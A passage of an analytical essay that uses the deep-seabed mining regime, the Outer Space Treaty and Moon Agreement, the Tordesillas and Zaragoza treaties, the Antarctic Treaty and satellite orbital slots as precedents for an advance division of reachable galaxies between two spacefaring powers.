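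This is a form of common ownership, but the negotiators preserved the incentive to mine by letting companies keep most of the profit. The joint owners also did not need to agree on what the seabed was for, because they could sell the nodules and divide the money, which they could not do with a distant galaxy.

More than 150 countries took over 14 years to write the treaty. According to the United Nations (2025), industrial countries wanted guaranteed access to the minerals, while countries with mines on land feared that seabed metals would ruin them. Nearly every country wanted free navigation. The conference therefore treated the whole law of the sea as one package, so that a government that disliked the mining rules would have to accept them to get the shipping rules.

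### One site for the miner and one for the Authority

The negotiators also disagreed about who should mine. Many developing countries wanted the Authority to do it through a company of its own, the Enterprise. Industrial countries wanted their own firms to do it. The compromise, the "parallel system", allows both, and Annex III of the Convention sets out how it works:

1. The applicant chooses an area big and rich enough for two mines.
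2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority all its data on both.
3. The Authority has 45 days to choose one part, or 90 if it asks an independent expert to check that the data are complete.
4. When the applicant signs its contract, it gets the other part, and the Authority's choice becomes a reserved area.
5. Only the Enterprise, a developing country or a company that such a country sponsors may apply to work in the reserved area.

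This is divide-and-choose, but the divider knows far more than the chooser. Suppose an applicant's surveys show that one part is worth 60 and the other 40. If it reports both as 50, the Authority picks blindly and the applicant keeps 60 or 40 with equal odds, for an average of 50, the same as from an equal split. But if it makes the poorer part look better, the Authority takes that part and the applicant keeps 60. The fairness of the procedure therefore depends on the accuracy of the applicant's data.

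Other kinds of seabed deposit are small and patchy, so dividing them equally would require a lot of expensive surveying. The Authority later let applicants for those deposits offer a stake in their business instead of a site. A party dividing galaxies it has seen only as they were billions of years ago would also find it hard to make the shares equal, although its rival could have equally good telescopes.

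The parallel system also gives companies a reason to hurry. The Authority takes up applications in the order it receives them, and each applicant chooses where to look. Suppose there are four sites, two worth 100 and two worth 60. If each company could take one site, the first two companies would get 100 each. Under the parallel system, the first company offers both of the best sites and keeps one, leaving the second with a site worth 60. Although the system was meant to share the seabed, it gives the first company an advantage of 40 that it wouldn't otherwise have. An advance division avoids this by allotting everything at once.

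Developing countries did gain access to reserved areas, at least formally. Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, sponsored companies called NORI and TOML, which obtained exploration contracts in reserved areas in 2011 and 2012. Both companies now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. A small state that has a claim but no ship will look for a partner that has one, and the partner will want most of the profit. A country with claims to galaxies but no probes would be in the same position, and it could not check afterwards that its partner had kept the bargain.

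### Paying off the early investors

By 1982 several countries and groups of companies had spent heavily on surveys and did not want to wait behind newcomers. The conference covered them in a separate resolution, which the International Seabed Authority's *The Law of the Sea* (2001) reprints with the treaty. An investor that had spent at least $30 million by 1 January 1983 could register as a "pioneer". It received the sole right to explore an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, had to give up half of it over eight years, and would have priority over other applicants when mining began. Each pioneer also had to offer the Authority a second site of equal value, so the Authority began with a stock of reserved areas.

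The cut-off date fell eight months after the conference adopted the resolution, which gave an investor slightly short of $30 million time to spend the rest. Developing countries had until 1985. The advance notice did little harm because the sum was small, but an advance division of the universe that rewarded those who had built launchers by a pre-announced deadline would set off a rush to build them.

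Pioneers could not register until they had settled any overlaps between their areas. France, Japan and the Soviet Union had surveyed some of the same ground in the Pacific, and they agreed on boundaries in 1986 and 1987 after long negotiations. Seven pioneers eventually registered. The groups led by American companies did not, because they could get licences under national law instead.

### The American law and the 1994 rewrite

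Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, during the treaty talks. The act treats seabed mining, like fishing, as one of the "freedoms of the high seas", so anyone may take the minerals with reasonable regard for others, but nobody owns the seabed. American companies need a licence to explore and a permit to mine, and the first to file an adequate licence application has priority. Congress intended the act as a stopgap. The act allowed no mining before 1988 and taxed recovered minerals to pay for any sharing the treaty might require. The tax lapsed in 1990 before anyone owed it, but the act remains in force.

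In April 1982 the United States was one of four countries to vote against the Convention, while 130 voted for it. The Reagan administration objected to almost everything in Part XI that limited miners, and Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. By November 1993 enough countries had ratified the Convention for it to enter into force a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. They were about to have a Seabed Authority without the states that could pay for it or mine. Talks that the UN Secretary-General had begun in 1990 produced a new agreement in July 1994, which changed the terms as follows:

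| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms | No such duty |
| Output | A ceiling linked to growth in demand for nickel | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | It starts with joint ventures, and members owe it no finance |
| Fees | $500,000 to apply, then $1 million a year | $250,000 to apply, and no annual fee until mining begins |
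| Decisions | Large majorities of the 36-member Council | Three of the four biggest consumers, or three of the four biggest investors, can block a decision |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could bind the rest | That power no longer applies |

The reserved areas survived, but on weaker terms. If the Enterprise does not apply to work in a reserved area within 15 years, the company that gave up the area may apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

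The UN General Assembly resolution that adopted the Agreement provides that the Agreement and Part XI apply as a single instrument, and that any country ratifying the Convention after that accepts both. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within three years. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. Joining would give the United States a permanent seat on the Council.

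The package failed to bring in the United States because the country could get most of what it wanted without joining. *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a rule from NOAA, the American oceans and weather agency, restates the government's position that the Convention's provisions on traditional uses of the sea are customary law, which binds every country, but that Part XI and the 1994 Agreement are not. The United States therefore claims the navigation rights for its ships without accepting the mining rules for its miners. Anyone who hopes to tie the division of galaxies to a more immediate benefit, such as access to AI, would need to be able to withhold that benefit from countries that refuse to join.

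The timing of the 1994 agreement fits Moorhouse's suggestion that governments compromise more readily over distant gains. They fought over Part XI when they expected mining within a decade and agreed once it seemed a long way off. But the developing countries made the concessions, giving up most of what they had won. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, and central planning had lost much of its appeal, so governments might have agreed even if metal prices had stayed high.

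### What the treaty did while mining lost money

The treaty was only a small part of the reason nobody raced to mine the seabed between 1982 and 2025. From 1988, American companies could apply for mining permits without the Authority's consent, but none ever mined. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, a page updated in July 2026, lists two exploration licences, both issued to Lockheed Martin in 1984, and no mining permits. Low metal prices had held companies back whether or not their countries had joined the treaty.

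A defender of the treaty could reply that American companies held back because a licence from one country gave no protection against everyone else. Lockheed Martin's conduct gives this some support. It kept its American licences, but in 2013 its British subsidiary obtained an exploration contract from the Authority. The company could legally have done without the contract, so it probably wanted more secure title than the American licences gave it.

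The treaty did more to keep explorers apart. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Its contractors have worked for decades without fighting over sites. That is a success for claims to something nobody could yet use, but a contractor gave up very little by respecting a neighbour's claim when neither could make money.

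Meanwhile the Authority never finished its mining code, the rules on royalties, environmental limits and inspection that a company needs before it can mine. Its members had agreed on who could explore where and had left the terms of mining for later. To limit such delay, the 1994 Agreement gives the Council two years to finish the rules once a member gives notice that one of its companies wants to mine. After that, the Council must consider the application even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru gave notice on NORI's behalf in 2021, and the code was still unfinished when the two years ended in July 2023.

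### The race to file

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. Within a week, The Metals Company applied for a permit through an American subsidiary. Its application includes ground that NORI had explored under contract with the Authority.

NOAA then made the American route quicker with a January 2026 rule that lets companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. Previously, they needed the licence before they could apply for the permit. NOAA justified the change by citing decades of seabed mapping and better underwater robots. Commenters objected that no commercial mining had yet happened and that exploration was supposed to supply the evidence for judging a mine's effects.

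The Metals Company kept both routes open. On 19 January 2026 NORI asked the Authority to extend its exploration contract, which was due to end in July. NOAA's rule took effect on 21 January. The American subsidiary filed its combined application the next day, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA's USA B Exploration License Application*. The subsidiary amended the application in March, and by August NOAA had found that it contained all the required information, according to the agency's second notice titled *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026).

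On 9 November the company expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision may not be the final one on the permit. The trade magazine WorkBoat reported in August that NOAA must first certify the application, by judging the company's finances, technology and plans, and then prepare an environmental impact statement before it decides on the permit.

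The company's application to explore a second area is further along. NOAA certified it in May and began work on the impact statement in August. The area may hold a billion tonnes of nodules and covers about 122,000 square kilometres, whereas a pioneer under the treaty could keep at most 75,000. Conservation groups sued NOAA over the certification in September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) accuses the agency of withholding documents that the law required it to publish.

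Other companies have started to apply. Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reported that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had received a finding of "substantial compliance". Under the 1980 act, priority depends on the order in which companies file applications that meet this standard. This race to file paperwork has been fairly harmless so far, but it is still first possession, on a seabed that most of the world regards as already allotted.

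### The Authority's response

The Authority could not discipline the United States, so it turned to the company's subsidiaries, NORI and TOML. In July 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their contracts, and in March 2026 it took note that its legal commission had singled out two. NORI and TOML sued. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) points out that these were the first disputes between opposing parties to come before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court that hears cases about Part XI.

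NORI asked the judges to halt the inquiry. They let it continue but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions to NORI, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). They have not yet ruled on the dispute itself. The International Seabed Authority stresses this in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* and promises to carry on with its mandate.

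One part of The Metals Company is using the treaty's court to protect its rights under the treaty, while another part seeks a permit from a government that denies the treaty applies. This is galling, but the court is doing its job, because nobody would invest in a claim that the Authority could cancel at will. The same protections also slow down any penalty for abusing a claim. A company can change legal systems in three days, but the Authority needs more than a year to investigate it.

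The Council met again in July 2026 but ended its talks without a mining code, according to PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026). More than 40 governments now want a moratorium until scientists know more about the damage mining would do. At the same meeting, the Council extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The contract was presumably NORI's, which would otherwise have expired that week.

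The Metals Company left the international process partly because the mining code was unfinished and partly because it could apply for a permit under American law instead. I think the American law mattered more.

 Even a finished code would have charged royalties and set limits that a company could escape by filing in Washington.

### Where galaxies differ from nodules

A seabed mining company needs ports, crews and insurance for its ships, and a smelter and a buyer for its nodules. Members of the Convention have promised not to recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes outside Part XI, so they can make it hard for a company with only an American permit to get these services or sell its minerals. One commenter on NOAA's rule argued that few firms could still safely partner with such a company, because the work might conflict with their own contracts with the Authority. A probe, by contrast,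 needs no port or customer after launch, and what it builds in another galaxy never enters anyone's market.

Miners also held off for 40 years because they would have lost money on every tonne they lifted. The same metals come from mines on land, which limits what any nodule can be worth. By contrast, an early launch would use a few hours of sunlight for a mature civilisation, and nothing on Earth can substitute for a galaxy. Governments may therefore not have the decades for space that they had to write, reject and rewrite the seabed rules, especially if AI shortens the time between the first serious probe designs and the first launch.

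A rival also has less at stake at sea. If The Metals Company mines first, it gains some nodules and money, but China can still mine the next site. The company cannot use the nodules to keep everyone else off the ocean, whereas a power that captured the Sun's energy or the nearest thousand stars might be able to keep everyone else out of space.

One advantage of an advance division over the seabed treaty is that far fewer parties need to agree before it can work. Only those able to launch can start a race, and there may be just two of them, while the seabed talks had to satisfy more than 150 governments. However, the United States could stay out of Part XI for four decades without doing much damage because nobody was ready to mine, whereas if either A or B stayed out of a division of the galaxies, the other would have no reason to wait.

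## The Moon Agreement and the ban on claiming territory in space

Every country able to launch spacecraft belongs to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from claiming territory beyond Earth but doesn't set rules for who may use what. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, counted 110 parties to it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by committing its members to work out how to manage and share the Moon's resources once mining was close, but no country able to launch spacecraft had ratified it when Haqq-Misra wrote.

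### What Article II forbids

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation" or in any other way. The United States therefore gained no part of the Moon by landing people there first, and it wouldn't gain any by running a base there for a century. Article I lets all states explore and use space, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

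Article II doesn't mention companies or minerals. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay that defends space as a commons, asks whether the ban covers private owners as well as states, and whether it covers resources that someone has already removed. The possible answers give three main readings:

| Reading of Article II | Can anyone own a planet? | Can anyone own ore they have dug up? |
|---|---|---|
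| It binds only states | Yes, private owners | Yes |
| It covers all territory, but not extracted resources | No | Yes |
| It covers territory and resources | No | No |

Most lawyers reject the first reading, according to The Space Review. Article VI also requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies in space, so a private claim would need the backing of a state, and states are barred from making such claims.

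The dispute over resources is much more evenly balanced. Supporters of mining point out that Article II never mentions resources and compare a miner to a fishing crew, which owns its catch but not the sea. *Space Resources*, from the International Institute of Space Law, describes an emerging consensus in favour of extraction that respects the ban on appropriation. Opponents can reply that ore, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself, so a miner who empties a site has appropriated it "by means of use". *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, calls the legality of space mining highly controversial among states and experts.

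Fishing is a poor comparison for self-copying machines, which would use up all of Mercury in Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan. If extracting material doesn't count as appropriation, a company could take the planet apart without ever claiming it. The company would own the vast number of solar collectors it had built, because under Article VIII owners keep their rights to objects they land or construct on a celestial body.

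On this second reading, the treaty leaves the incentive for a launch race in place. A cannot own Andromeda, but it may use whatever its probes find there. B cannot reserve Andromeda before arriving, so it can secure the galaxy's resources only by getting there first.

### Whether a division would break the treaty

A treaty that gave A and B half the reachable universe each would almost certainly count as national appropriation. Article II covers appropriation by any means, which leaves little room to exempt claims that two states grant each other. Calling the grant "exclusive use" instead of ownership wouldn't help much, because use is one of the means the article names, and a right to keep others out conflicts with free access under Article I.

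A treaty would have a better chance if it contained only promises to stay away. A would promise not to send probes to one list of galaxies, and B would promise not to send any to the other. Neither would claim anything; each would only give up some of its own freedom to explore. Critics could fairly call this appropriation in disguise, since the effect on A and B would be the same as if they had claimed the galaxies. But other countries would not be bound, so if Nigeria later built probes, it could lawfully send them to any galaxy on either list. That would matter little while only two powers could launch, but the treaty would have to bring in each new power before it was ready to launch.

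The parties could also give title to an international body that licensed galaxies to them, and argue that this was not *national* appropriation. Or they could amend the treaty, though an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

Any member may also leave the treaty on a year's notice. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines would take 31 years to consume Mercury, so on the permissive reading of Article II, a power could wait 30 years before giving notice and still leave lawfully before it launched. Powers that could agree to divide the universe could surely deal with Article II, but the treaty would do little to make them keep their agreement.

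### Article 11 of the Moon Agreement

The Soviet Union asked the UN to prepare a treaty on the Moon in 1971, as Dula recounts in a law article from the time of the treaty's adoption. By 1979 developing countries had pressed for much more than a ban on claims. Article 11 of the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* has eight paragraphs:

1. The Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind, the phrase that the seabed negotiators also adopted.
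2. No state may appropriate the Moon.
3. No state, organisation or person may own its surface, what lies beneath, or natural resources "in place".
4. All members may explore and use it on equal terms.
5. Members undertake to set up an international regime for exploiting its resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".
6. Members report any resources they discover.
7. The regime's purposes include orderly development, sensible management and an equitable sharing of the benefits.
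8. All activities involving the Moon's resources must be compatible with those purposes and with the Agreement's rules on collecting scientific samples.

The words "in place" suggest that a miner may own minerals after removing them, which is close to the middle reading of Article II. Equitable sharing can be unequal, because the regime must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that contributed to exploration. A poor country and a country that had spent $100 billion on rockets could each cite the clause to claim a larger share, and the clause contains no formula for deciding between them.

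The Agreement also doesn't specify who decides when mining is about to become feasible. The country closest to mining would know best but have the least reason to tell the others. A third of the members can request a conference to review the treaty and consider the regime, but a majority must consent. Nobody has set up the regime, and the text is unclear on whether members may mine before it exists.

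### Why the space powers stayed out

Haqq-Misra attributes the Agreement's failure largely to its common heritage principle. Countries that had paid to develop spaceflight would have had to share what they earned, under rules from a new international authority. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) found that critics objected almost exclusively to this principle, but they considered most of the criticism unjustified. They argued that clear legal rules for the Moon are needed to avoid conflict and attract investors.

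This defence has some merit, since Article 11 fixes no royalties and the space powers would have helped write the regime. But a power that stayed out didn't have to guess how much "equitable" sharing would require of it. It also gave up very little, because the Outer Space Treaty already guaranteed its access to the Moon.

The United Nations lists 17 parties to the Moon Agreement, among them Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands. France and India signed in the early 1980s but never ratified, and the United States, Russia and China never signed. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023 and ceased to be a party a year later. *Saudi Arabia's Moon Ambitions*, from Middle East Space Monitor, describes a large space programme with serious lunar plans, so the country seems to have left at about the time it became interested in the Moon. No other party has left, according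 to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*.

This fits the worry that governments give up claims to distant resources only while they think those resources are worthless. Australia is a partial counterexample, because it joined the same American-led programme as Saudi Arabia but has remained a party to the Moon Agreement.

### National laws and safety zones

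Countries that wanted space mining wrote their own rules. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell space resources they have obtained, and that states the country is not claiming any celestial body. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Italy passed a comprehensive space law in June 2025. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* counts it among a new generation of such laws.

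The American law is unclear about when ownership begins, and Durrani discusses conflicting interpretations of its phrase "space resources obtained". If a company obtains ice only by digging it up, the law resembles fishing law. If finding a deposit were enough, the company would own ice still in the ground, which is much closer to owning the ground. National laws like this one also can't settle disputes between countries. An American court can protect a company's ice from an American thief, but it can't give the company a crater that a Chinese crew also wants.

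In October 2020, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles meant to coordinate such activities without a new treaty. Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026) reported the 77th signature in October. The Accords cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or national security (SpacePolicyOnline, *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, 2026). China and Russia, which plan to explore the Moon together, have not signed.

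Signatories of the Artemis Accords affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", as quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. They also agree to use safety zones around their operations, one of the main provisions listed in The Australia Today's *Who Will Own the Moon?*. A country tells others where it is working and what might cause harmful interference, and they coordinate with it before coming close. Everyone keeps the right of free access, and the zone should be no larger than the work requires and should end when the work does.

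A safety zone makes sense around a rocket that throws up dust on landing. But if the work never stopped, the zone could give the first arrival lasting control of a scarce site, such as a patch of ice near the Moon's south pole. In another galaxy, the work might be harvesting a star's light, which could go on for billions of years. Because the zone would begin only when the machines arrived, a party relying on one has to get there first, whereas a party with an advance claim can launch late without losing its claim.

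### The UN working group in late 2026

The UN's space committee has not settled whether these national mining laws are legal. In 2025 some members still argued that the laws violate Article II, while others defended them, according to NSS (2025), a report by the National Space Society. A working group of the committee's legal subcommittee, chaired by Steven Freeland, one of the three defenders of the Moon Agreement, is trying to find common ground.

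The group has a five-year plan that ends in 2027, according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page by UNOOSA, the UN's space office. It published its first draft principles in March 2025 and has revised them repeatedly. In October 2025, members still disagreed about a proposed clause on extraction, worded almost exactly like the one in the Accords. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the clause among four proposals that had not reached a "common understanding".

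In September 2026 Freeland issued a consolidated draft after selecting, combining or removing earlier alternatives (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). The group held the first of six planned meetings on 24 September, ahead of the subcommittee's session in April 2027. If the group reaches consensus, the whole committee must also agree, and the General Assembly may then adopt the principles as a resolution.

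The principles won't be legally binding, though Ünüvar thinks they may become the foundations of international law on space resources. They are also unlikely to decide who gets what. The group's mandate mentions benefit-sharing as a possible subject for further work, so its members may well postpone that question, which the Moon Agreement left open in 1979.

### How far the rules reach

The Moon Agreement applies only within the solar system, but the Outer Space Treaty has no such limit. Haqq-Misra argues that its Articles I and II apply between the stars exactly as they do near Earth. A state that reached Alpha Centauri could use local resources but could not claim the system.

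Other articles would be much harder to follow at that distance. States must continuously supervise their companies, but a supervisor on Earth would get news from Alpha Centauri more than four years late, and none from most of the reachable universe. Members may also visit one another's installations to inspect them, which Haqq-Misra thinks may be infeasible between stars. A strict reading of Article IV would keep interstellar missions and settlements free of all weapons. Owners would then depend on everyone else's restraint, even if defence is easier than attack, because they could not prepare defences.

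Haqq-Misra also describes a proposal to interpret "outer space" as everything beyond one's home planet. He applies it to weapons, but it might affect ownership too. Settlers born on a distant planet could argue that the planet is not outer space to them, so Article II doesn't stop them from owning it, in which case the ban would protect a planet only until people settled there.

He doubts that new treaties will fill these gaps. Based on the history of the seabed and the Moon, he expects major space powers to resist new authorities, refuse compulsory sharing and stay out of new space treaties, though he calls this a working hypothesis that may prove wrong. This hypothesis counts strongly against a division that gives large shares to countries unable to launch, but less against a bargain between A and B. Under the Moon Agreement the powers would have had to give something up, whereas A and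 B could each gain more from a division than from a race.

### What the promise to agree later achieved

No state has claimed the Moon or a planet since 1967. The Outer Space Treaty is part of the reason, since even governments that promote mining take care to deny that they are claiming territory. But the rule has been easy to obey, because nobody could have done much with the territory.

The Moon Agreement's promise of a later regime achieved much less. It didn't stop governments from passing their own mining laws or dividing into rival lunar programmes, and it gave its members no shares to defend when that happened. Article 11 also postponed the bargain until one side would probably be in a stronger position to negotiate, which is a drawback even if there is a case for postponing some allocations so that people can think longer.

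Suppose ten countries are equally likely to be the first to mine a deposit worth 100, and the first takes everything. Each can expect 10 on average, so a cautious country would accept a guaranteed tenth. If mining is about to become feasible and one country has a 90% chance of being first, that country can expect 90 and has little reason to accept a tenth. The odds were not even in 1979, when only the United States had landed people on the Moon, but the winner was less certain then than it will be when a country is ready to mine.

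The trigger in Article 11 would work even worse for probes. A lunar mine takes years to build, and other countries' spacecraft can see the work, but B might not learn that interstellar launches had become feasible until A's probes had left.

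## Tordesillas, Antarctica and satellite slots

The Moon Agreement put off deciding who gets what, but in 1494 Spain and Portugal divided lands that neither had seen. Governments have since tried gentler methods. In Antarctica, they agreed to stop adding to their rival claims without resolving them. Above the equator, they reserved an orbital slot for every country's satellites.

### A line through the ocean

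In 1493 Pope Alexander VI gave Spain the right to take unknown non-Christian lands west of a line 100 leagues (about 600 kilometres) beyond the Azores. John II of Portugal objected that this left his ships too little room for their African voyages. On 7 June 1494 the two crowns signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Spain would have everything west of it and Portugal everything east.

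*The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* (Blair and Robertson, 2004) includes a translation of the treaty. Each crown promised not to send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If its ships found land on the wrong side anyway, it had to hand that land over at once, so getting there first gave it no claim. Columbus was then at sea, and the treaty let Spain keep whatever its ships found by 20 June in the last 120 of the 370 leagues. That was 13 days after the signing, too soon for anyone to fit out a ship to exploit the exception.

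The two crowns agreed on a line but could not locate it, because sailors had no reliable way to measure longitude. The treaty called for a joint voyage within ten months to find it, with pilots and astronomers from each side aboard the other's ships. In 1495 the monarchs postponed the voyage until someone found land near the line. Meanwhile, Spain promised to have its mapmakers draw the line on their maps.

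### The Moluccas and the far side of the world

The treaty also didn't specify whether the line continued around the globe. Edward Gaylord Bourne, who wrote the introduction to Blair and Robertson's collection, thinks the crowns expected priority of discovery to settle ownership if their explorers met on the other side. The Portuguese sailed east and reached the Moluccas, the islands where cloves grew, in 1512. Magellan then won Spanish backing for a westward voyage by arguing that the islands lay in Spain's half of the world. The competition had moved to the part the treaty left undivided. If a division of the universe listed galaxies but omitted the gas between them, competition could similarly move to the gas.

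After Magellan's ships reached the Moluccas, Spain and Portugal both claimed the islands. In April 1524 each crown sent nine judges (three lawyers, three astronomers and three pilots) to the border near Badajoz, and both suspended voyages to the Moluccas during the talks. The judges argued for weeks about which of the Cape Verde islands to measure the line from. In 1494 Portugal had wanted the line as far west as possible, but moving it west would also move its continuation on the other side of the world west, towards India, and put the Moluccas in Spain's half. So Portugal now argued for measuring from Sal, in the east of the group, while Spain argued for the westernmost island.

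The choice of island shifted the line by only about four degrees, while the two sides' globes differed by 46 degrees on the distance from Sal to the Moluccas. The modern figures below take the line's position from Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*. The Moluccas belong to Portugal if they are less than 180 degrees east of the line.

| Whose figures | Line to Sal | Sal to the Moluccas | Total | Owner |
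|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1524 | 26° | 183° | 209° | Spain |
| Portugal, 1524 | 22° | 137° | 159° | Portugal |
| Modern | 24° | 150° | 174° | Portugal |

Each side's own distances would have given it the Moluccas, whichever island they had chosen to measure from. Portugal was right that the islands were its own, although its estimate of the distance was 13 degrees too short. The Spanish judges accused Portugal of shortening the route on its maps and burning old ones. Portugal proposed measuring longitude by eclipses and the position of the moon, but Spain replied that this would take far longer than the two months allowed. With equal numbers on each side and no umpire, the 1524 meeting ended without a verdict. The crowns might have agreed on a method in 1494, before they knew which answer would give them the Moluccas and their cloves.

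Charles I of Spain settled the dispute by selling his claim for 350,000 ducats in the Treaty of Zaragoza (1529). According to Princeton University Library, he needed funds for his European wars and had married Isabella of Portugal in 1526. He could barely use the claim anyway, since Guampedia's *Treaty of Zaragoza* describes the voyage back from the islands to Mexico as almost impossible at the time.

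The new treaty drew a second line 297.5 leagues east of the Moluccas. To avoid another dispute like the one at Badajoz, both kings would sign copies of one chart, and the islands would legally lie where the chart put them, even if they were really somewhere else. Parties dividing galaxies could use an agreed catalogue in the same way, so that measurements from better telescopes wouldn't be grounds for renegotiating.

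Zaragoza also had a way to catch cheats. If suspect spices turned up in either king's ports, officials had to impound them until a joint expedition established where they came from. Charles could cancel the sale by repaying the money, but he would lose that right if he sent ships across the line. These rules relied on smugglers bringing their cloves home to sell, so they would not work for distant galaxies.

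### The people the treaties left out

The treaties bound only Spain and Portugal. The Map as History's *The treaties of Tordesillas 1494 and Saragossa 1529* reports that no other European power recognised either treaty. Francis I of France demanded to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him, and the Dutch later took the Moluccas from Portugal. World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* points out that the negotiators at Tordesillas gave no thought to local populations or their borders. The Moluccas had their own sultans, whose consent neither king needed for the sale.

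Even the two signatories respected the lines less as travel got easier. In 1565 a Spanish expedition found a usable route back across the Pacific, and Spain settled the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side of the Zaragoza line. Portuguese settlers in Brazil pushed far west of the Tordesillas line. In 1750 the crowns agreed to abandon both lines and base the border mostly on the territory each already held.

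The division between Spain and Portugal lasted longest where neither side could easily reach the other's share. A and B would have an advantage over them if defence dominance holds, because a latecomer could not seize a settled galaxy as the Dutch seized the Moluccas. But most galaxies would stay empty for billions of years, and a third power that learned to launch in that time could reach many of them first.

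### Freezing claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom all claimed parts of Antarctica, and some claims overlapped. Other countries recognised none of them. The United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim", according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023).

A country normally strengthens its claim to land by occupying it, so every new base in Antarctica gave rivals a reason to build another. Twelve countries, including all seven claimants, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959 to stop this. Under Article IV, reproduced in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), no member gives up its claim or recognises anyone else's by joining. Nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

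Suppose Argentina and Britain claim the same bay. Before the Antarctic Treaty, an Argentine station there would have weakened Britain's claim unless Britain built one too. Under Article IV, a new station has no effect on either claim, so both countries can leave the bay empty for 50 years without weakening their positions. Governments that could never have agreed on a border were able to sign because the treaty didn't require them to give up their claims.

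A rule like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty would do much less to prevent a launch race than a race in Antarctica, because it cancels only the legal value of arriving first. An Antarctic station costs money and produces mainly data, so without that legal value there is little reason to race. But a party that reaches a galaxy first can use its stars even if a treaty denies it title.

Members of the Antarctic Treaty can easily check on one another. Any voting member may send observers anywhere in Antarctica at any time, including into stations and onto ships in port, and may inspect from the air. All members must announce their expeditions and stations in advance.

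The treaty also gives a vote to any country that joins later, for as long as it carries out "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. India and China both joined in 1983 and had votes by 1985. Spain and Portugal never offered France or the Dutch anything comparable. The Antarctic rule encourages countries to build stations they might not otherwise want, but a race to do science is fairly harmless.

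Leaving the Antarctic Treaty takes at least four years, compared with one for the Outer Space Treaty. Since 1991, any voting member has been able to call a review conference. If the conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect after two years, a member may give notice of withdrawal and leave two years later.

The hardest test came when governments began to think that Antarctica might have minerals worth mining. In 1988 they finished negotiating a *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which had to satisfy both countries that claim territory and countries that recognise no claims. Australia and France then turned against it, and it never took effect. In 1991 the members signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Antarctic Treaty*. Banning mining was easier than agreeing on who owned the ore,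 but the members gave up very little, since nobody was making money from Antarctic mines. The freeze has lasted for more than 60 years, but no member has had a strong material reason to break it, whereas A and B would have one from the start.

### First come, first served in orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites that are close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other's signals, which makes good positions scarce. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio, manages these positions.

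In most frequency bands, a government files for an orbital position and resolves any interference problems with governments that filed earlier. It gains international recognition when the ITU records its frequencies in a master register. Filing is much cheaper than building a satellite, so governments have filed for positions they had no plans to use themselves. In the late 1980s Tonga, with about 100,000 people, applied for 16 positions. Other countries and satellite operators protested, and it settled for six, which it rented out.

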